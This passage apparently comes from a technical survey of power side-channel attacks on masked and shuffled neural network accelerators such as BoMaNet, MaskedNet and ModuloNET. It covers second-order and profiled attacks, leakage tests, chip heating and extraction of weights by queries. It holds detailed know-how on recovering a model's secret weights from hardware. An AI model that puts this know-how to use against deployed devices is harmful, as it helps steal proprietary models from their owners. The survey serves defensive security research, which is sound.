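In the hidden layer, the second-order attack on the masked circuit needed no more traces than the first-order attack on the unmasked one. Squaring should make the attack harder, so the counts may be rough.

BoMaNet, which uses Boolean shares throughout, did better. Dubey and colleagues ran a second-order leakage test on the complete design and found no leakage in a million traces. The test examined each moment in the traces separately. Collecting more traces would have taken too long, so the researchers tested a single masked AND gate at 1.5 MHz, which showed no leakage even with 10 million traces. They then ran 32 copies of the gate with the same inputs. The second-order test clearly detected leakage in 500,000 traces, while the first-order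 test still found none.

If the 32 copies draw power in step, the signal is 32 times as strong, which has the same effect as dividing the noise variance by 1,024. By the formula for two shares, this can cut the number of traces needed by a factor of up to about a million. The experiment therefore confirms that the gate has the second-order leak expected of two shares, but it is weak evidence of how many traces an attack on the whole network would take.

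### Adding shuffling or more shares

Shuffling makes a second-order attack harder because the attacker no longer knows when the two shares leak. If MaskedNet's 1,024 neurons ran in random order, an attack on one moment would need $1{,}024^2$ times as many traces, or 3.9 billion. An attacker who added up the centred squares over all 1,024 moments might need only 3.8 million. At MaskedNet's speed, the first attack would take about two weeks of computation and the second about 19 minutes. The summing attack would be harder than this estimate suggests because it mixes weights from different neurons.

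The 2021 version of BoMaNet combines masking with shuffling, which starts from a random neuron. Dubey and colleagues report that shuffling raised its second-order security to at least 3 million traces in a low-noise set-up. This does not show how much shuffling helped, because the unshuffled design had not leaked either when they stopped testing at a million traces. They describe only first-order tests of the shuffled version.

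Another option is to use three shares, which forces the attacker to combine three readings. If the chip handles all three at once, the attacker can cube the centred readings instead of squaring them. Extending the one-bit example gives these numbers:

| Shares | Products in a masked AND gate | Random bits per AND gate | Relative traces, noise variance 1 | Noise variance 10 | Noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
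| 1 (unmasked) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 41 | 401 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 881 | 80,801 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 127 | about 33,000 | about 27 million |

Adding a third share multiplies the number of traces an attack needs by about 340 at high noise but only by 7 at low noise. The overhead is the same at both noise levels. Each masked AND gate multiplies every share of one bit by every share of the other and needs one random bit for each pair of shares, so three random bits instead of one. BoMaNet's ripple-carry adder has 60 such gates, so it would need about 510 million random bits per image instead of 170 million.

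Three shares don't guarantee second-order security. The MIT chip uses three, but each block of its AND gate receives two of them, so an attacker who observes two blocks can obtain all three. Dubey and colleagues warn that designers can't simply extend a masking scheme to more shares, because Moos and others found flaws in several such extensions, both within gadgets and between them.

### When a negative result is credible

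An attack can fail because the device is secure or because the equipment is too poor to detect the leak. To tell which, researchers switch off the random number generator, which removes the masks, and confirm that the first-order attack then succeeds. They also run a second-order attack with the masks on, which should succeed against two shares given enough traces.

The checks also show how large a leak could have gone unnoticed. The number of traces needed to detect a leak is inversely proportional to the square of its signal. MaskedNet's activation function leaked after 200 traces without masks but not after 100,000 with them, so masking weakened the leak by a factor of at least $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. For the hidden layer of the rebuilt ModuloNET, the counts were 230,000 without masks and 500,000 with them. That shows a reduction by a factor of at least 1.5, so a leak two-thirds as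 strong as the original could have gone undetected. The leakage test, which found nothing in two million traces of that design, is better evidence.

Leakage tests can also give false alarms. At a single moment, chance produces a t-score beyond 4.5 about 7 times in a million. A BoMaNet trace has 15 million samples, so about 100 of them would exceed this limit by chance if they were independent. Dubey and colleagues report no such crossings after the input layer, which suggests that neighbouring samples are strongly correlated. A single crossing is still weak evidence of a leak, so testers can repeat the measurement and count only the moments that exceed the limit both times.

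### Dependence on inputs and dependence on weights

Both groups of traces in a leakage test use the same weights, so the test detects whether power depends on the input. This is only indirectly related to whether someone can recover a weight:

| What leaks | Result of the test | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A raw pixel | Leakage | None, if the attacker chose the image |
| A pixel multiplied by a weight | Leakage | CPA can recover the weight |
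| The weight alone, as the device reads it from memory | No leakage | A profiled attack may recover it |
| Two shares that each look random | No first-order leakage | A second-order attack can recover the weight |

The leak in BoMaNet's input layer could fit either of the first two rows. The circuit loads a pixel every 101 cycles, which is enough to push the t-scores over the limit even if the masks protect the weights perfectly. Dubey and colleagues attribute the leak to this loading, but a CPA attack on the first layer's weights would have tested this more directly.

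### The effort of measuring a whole inference

The oscilloscope took 125 million samples per second, so each trace of a complete BoMaNet inference contained 15 million samples. Recording 2 million traces took a week and produced about 28 terabytes of data. Calculating one plot of t-scores then took three days on a fast desktop computer. Dubey and colleagues estimate that recording 100 million traces, as researchers have done to test AES, would take about a year.

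Because testing a full inference takes a lot of effort, researchers either shrink the network, as with ModuloNET, or record only a short stretch of the inference. Engineers who test RSA, an older encryption method with long computations, likewise often examine only the first few steps. Testing a short stretch works well for repetitive circuits, but it can miss leaks that occur only where one kind of operation follows another. The short tests of BoMaNet's later versions therefore included a transition between two layers.

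### Testing the frequency spectrum

An attacker can try to undo shuffling by converting each trace into its frequency spectrum, which gives the magnitude of the power variation at each frequency. Moving a peak in time doesn't change these magnitudes. For example, the traces 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 5, 1 both have spectral magnitudes of 8, 4, 4 and 4.

Dubey and colleagues ran a leakage test on the spectra of 2 million traces of the masked and shuffled BoMaNet, and all t-scores stayed within the limit. The result is weak evidence about the shuffling, because the masks were on and a first-order test should then find nothing with or without shuffling. A test with shuffling on and masks off would have shown whether analysing spectra undoes the shuffling.

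The spectrum test may also have been less sensitive than the ordinary test, which still found weak leakage in the input layer of the shuffled design. A spectrum combines a whole stretch of the trace, so noise from other moments can hide a brief leak.

### The Anderson–Darling test

The t-test compares averages, so it misses leaks that change only the spread or shape of the readings, as in the example with two shares. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, proposed the Anderson–Darling test instead. It sorts the readings from both groups into one list and checks whether they are evenly mixed. With $n$ readings per group, let $M_i$ be the number of readings from the first group among the $i$ lowest. The statistic is

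$$A^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2n-1}\frac{(2M_i-i)^2}{i\,(2n-i)}$$

If both groups follow the same distribution, $M_i$ stays close to $i/2$ and $A^2$ averages about 1. Suppose one group has the readings 1, 2, 7 and 8 and the other has 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both average 4.5, so the t-score is 0. $A^2$ is only 1.1 with so few readings, but the same pattern with 50 readings per group gives about 12.5. Mikulec and colleagues set the limit at 11.18, which has the same false-alarm rate as a t-score limit of 4.5.

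They tested a neuron with 784 inputs on a Cortex-M4, using the shuffling code by Puškáč and colleagues. Only the first input varied, and each group had 25,000 traces. In one typical test, the t-scores never exceeded the limit, but the Anderson–Darling statistic exceeded it at three time points. This is weak evidence by itself, because the test covered 108,300 time points. If these were independent, chance would produce three or more crossings about 4% of the time. However, in all four settings, the statistic stayed above the limit from about 20,000 traces per group onward.

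The researchers then used the two most prominent peaks in a CPA attack with 50,000 traces. They multiplied the power readings at those two peaks and compared the result with predictions for 10,000 candidate weights. The attack ranked the weight's correct exponent first, while the same attack using the t-test peaks did not. The exponent gives only the weight's rough size, here between 0.0625 and 0.125.

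The candidates have only 14 different exponents, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. Mikulec and colleagues averaged the rank over ten random orders of the traces, but all ten orders contain the same traces once 50,000 are used, so the final result is a single success. It also comes from one weight, which the attacker knew lay between −0.5 and 0.5.

One of the two moments is less than 100 clock cycles before the end of the neuron's computation. By then, the running sum contains almost every product, whatever order they were added in. The attack may therefore have exploited the neuron's total, which shuffling doesn't hide, rather than the individual products.

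The Anderson–Darling test needs fewer choices than the chi-squared test, which also compares whole distributions. The chi-squared test required the researchers to sort the readings into bins, and the best number of bins ranged from 10 to 50 depending on the setting. They did not compare their method with a t-test on centred squares, which also detects differences in spread.

### Is it enough to outlast extraction by queries?

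Dubey and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a masked network only has to withstand attacks with as many traces as the number of queries needed to extract the model, which they put at a few million for networks similar to theirs. Two designs with two shares fail this standard, since second-order attacks succeeded with 3,700 traces on MaskedNet and 200,000 on the rebuilt ModuloNET. BoMaNet was tested with too few traces to show whether it meets the standard.

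The standard is also uncertain, because the difficulty of extraction depends on what the device reveals. The attack behind the 2021 estimate uses the network's scores. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) covers the harder case where the device returns only the winning class, as BoMaNet does. Each answer from a ten-class network gives at most 3.3 bits. BoMaNet has about 2.84 million one-bit weights, so recovering all of them exactly takes at least about 850,000 queries. A practical attack would probably need far more, although making an approximate copy could take fewer.

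A class-only attack presented at Eurocrypt 2025 requires work that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. However, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that a single neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack. The attacker needs an input that switches the neuron off, and finding one becomes exponentially harder with depth. The paper proposes recovering the missing parameters through deeper layers, which reduces the number of queries.

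Other recent work removes assumptions that made extraction hard to apply. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who don't know the network's structure, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks. This work makes the comparison with queries more relevant to ordinary networks, but no single figure could replace the few million of 2021.

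The argument holds best for a small, shallow ReLU network that returns its scores. It is weaker for a deep network and fails for a device that returns no answers, because power analysis works without them. It also doesn't carry over directly to BNNs, because the main extraction methods measure how a ReLU network's output changes with its input, and a BNN's sign activation is flat except at one point.

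Attackers can also combine power analysis with extraction by queries. The earlier attack on constant-time ReLU showed that power readings can reveal whether a neuron is active, which is hard to learn through class-only extraction. A leak too weak to reveal a weight could therefore still make extraction by queries easier.

### What happened when outsiders tested ModuloNET

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from their designers. Casalino and colleagues broke MACPruning, and Ganesan and colleagues broke software shuffling, but Mehta and colleagues appear to be the only outsiders who have published power attacks on a masked neural network. Some of that team had also designed HWGN2, the competing defence based on garbled circuits. The team had to rebuild ModuloNET from its description because the code was not public.

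The first version by Mehta and colleagues leaked after 100,000 traces. Using VERICA, a program that checks masked circuits mathematically, they traced the leak to the converter between Boolean and arithmetic shares. The converter passed the check when glitches were ignored but failed when they were included. ModuloNET pads its one-bit shares with random bits after reading them from memory. Mehta and colleagues instead padded the shares before storing them, and then found no first-order leakage in 2 million traces. The original designers had proved the converter secure only in a model that ignores glitches, but their own circuit may not have had the flaw, since their tests found no leak.

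Mehta and colleagues then heated the chip. Masking assumes that the shares leak independently, but circuits on one chip influence each other through the shared power supply, and heat changes the timing of their signals. An attacker can heat the chip without special equipment by writing images of alternating 0s and 1s into the input memory. In an hour-long test, this raised the chip's temperature to 72.9 °C, compared with 42.1 °C for normal images.

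| Condition | Traces for the hidden layer | Traces for the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order attack, no heating | Failed with 1 million | Failed with 500,000 |
| First-order attack, heated by the input memory | 880,000 | 200,000 |
| First-order attack, heated in a climate chamber | 70,000 | 110,000 |
| Second-order attack, no heating | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Heating through the input memory broke the first-order protection, but a second-order attack at normal temperature could do as well or better. The climate chamber further reduced the number of traces needed, but it costs more than $10,000. The set-up with the input memory was also partly artificial, because the researchers could not change the test inputs during a leakage test and added 120 memory blocks to imitate changing images. They measured the temperature on a different board with a chip of the same family.

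### Profiled attacks

An attacker who has profiled a second device can combine shares more efficiently than by squaring. Suppose the attacker reads each one-bit share correctly 90% of the time. XORing the two readings gives the right secret bit if both are correct or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. If each reading is correct only 60% of the time, the XOR is correct 52% of the time, so the attacker needs many traces to see any pattern. Researchers have trained neural networks to learn such combinations from traces of ciphers, without specifying where the shares are.

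There appears to be no published attack of this kind on a masked neural network. MaskedNet leaves profiled attacks as an open problem, and ModuloNET's threat model excludes them. For shuffled networks, the nearest example is a classifier that Ganesan and colleagues trained to recover the random order from divisions. The classifier worked on a single trace.

Leakage tests that use machine learning could partly fill this gap. In deep-learning leakage assessment, a neural network learns to distinguish two groups of traces, and can find leaks that are misaligned or spread over several moments. This method needs separate traces for training and testing, which would add to the effort for a design as slow as BoMaNet. Mikulec and colleagues know of no established method other than the t-test that researchers have used on neural network hardware or software.
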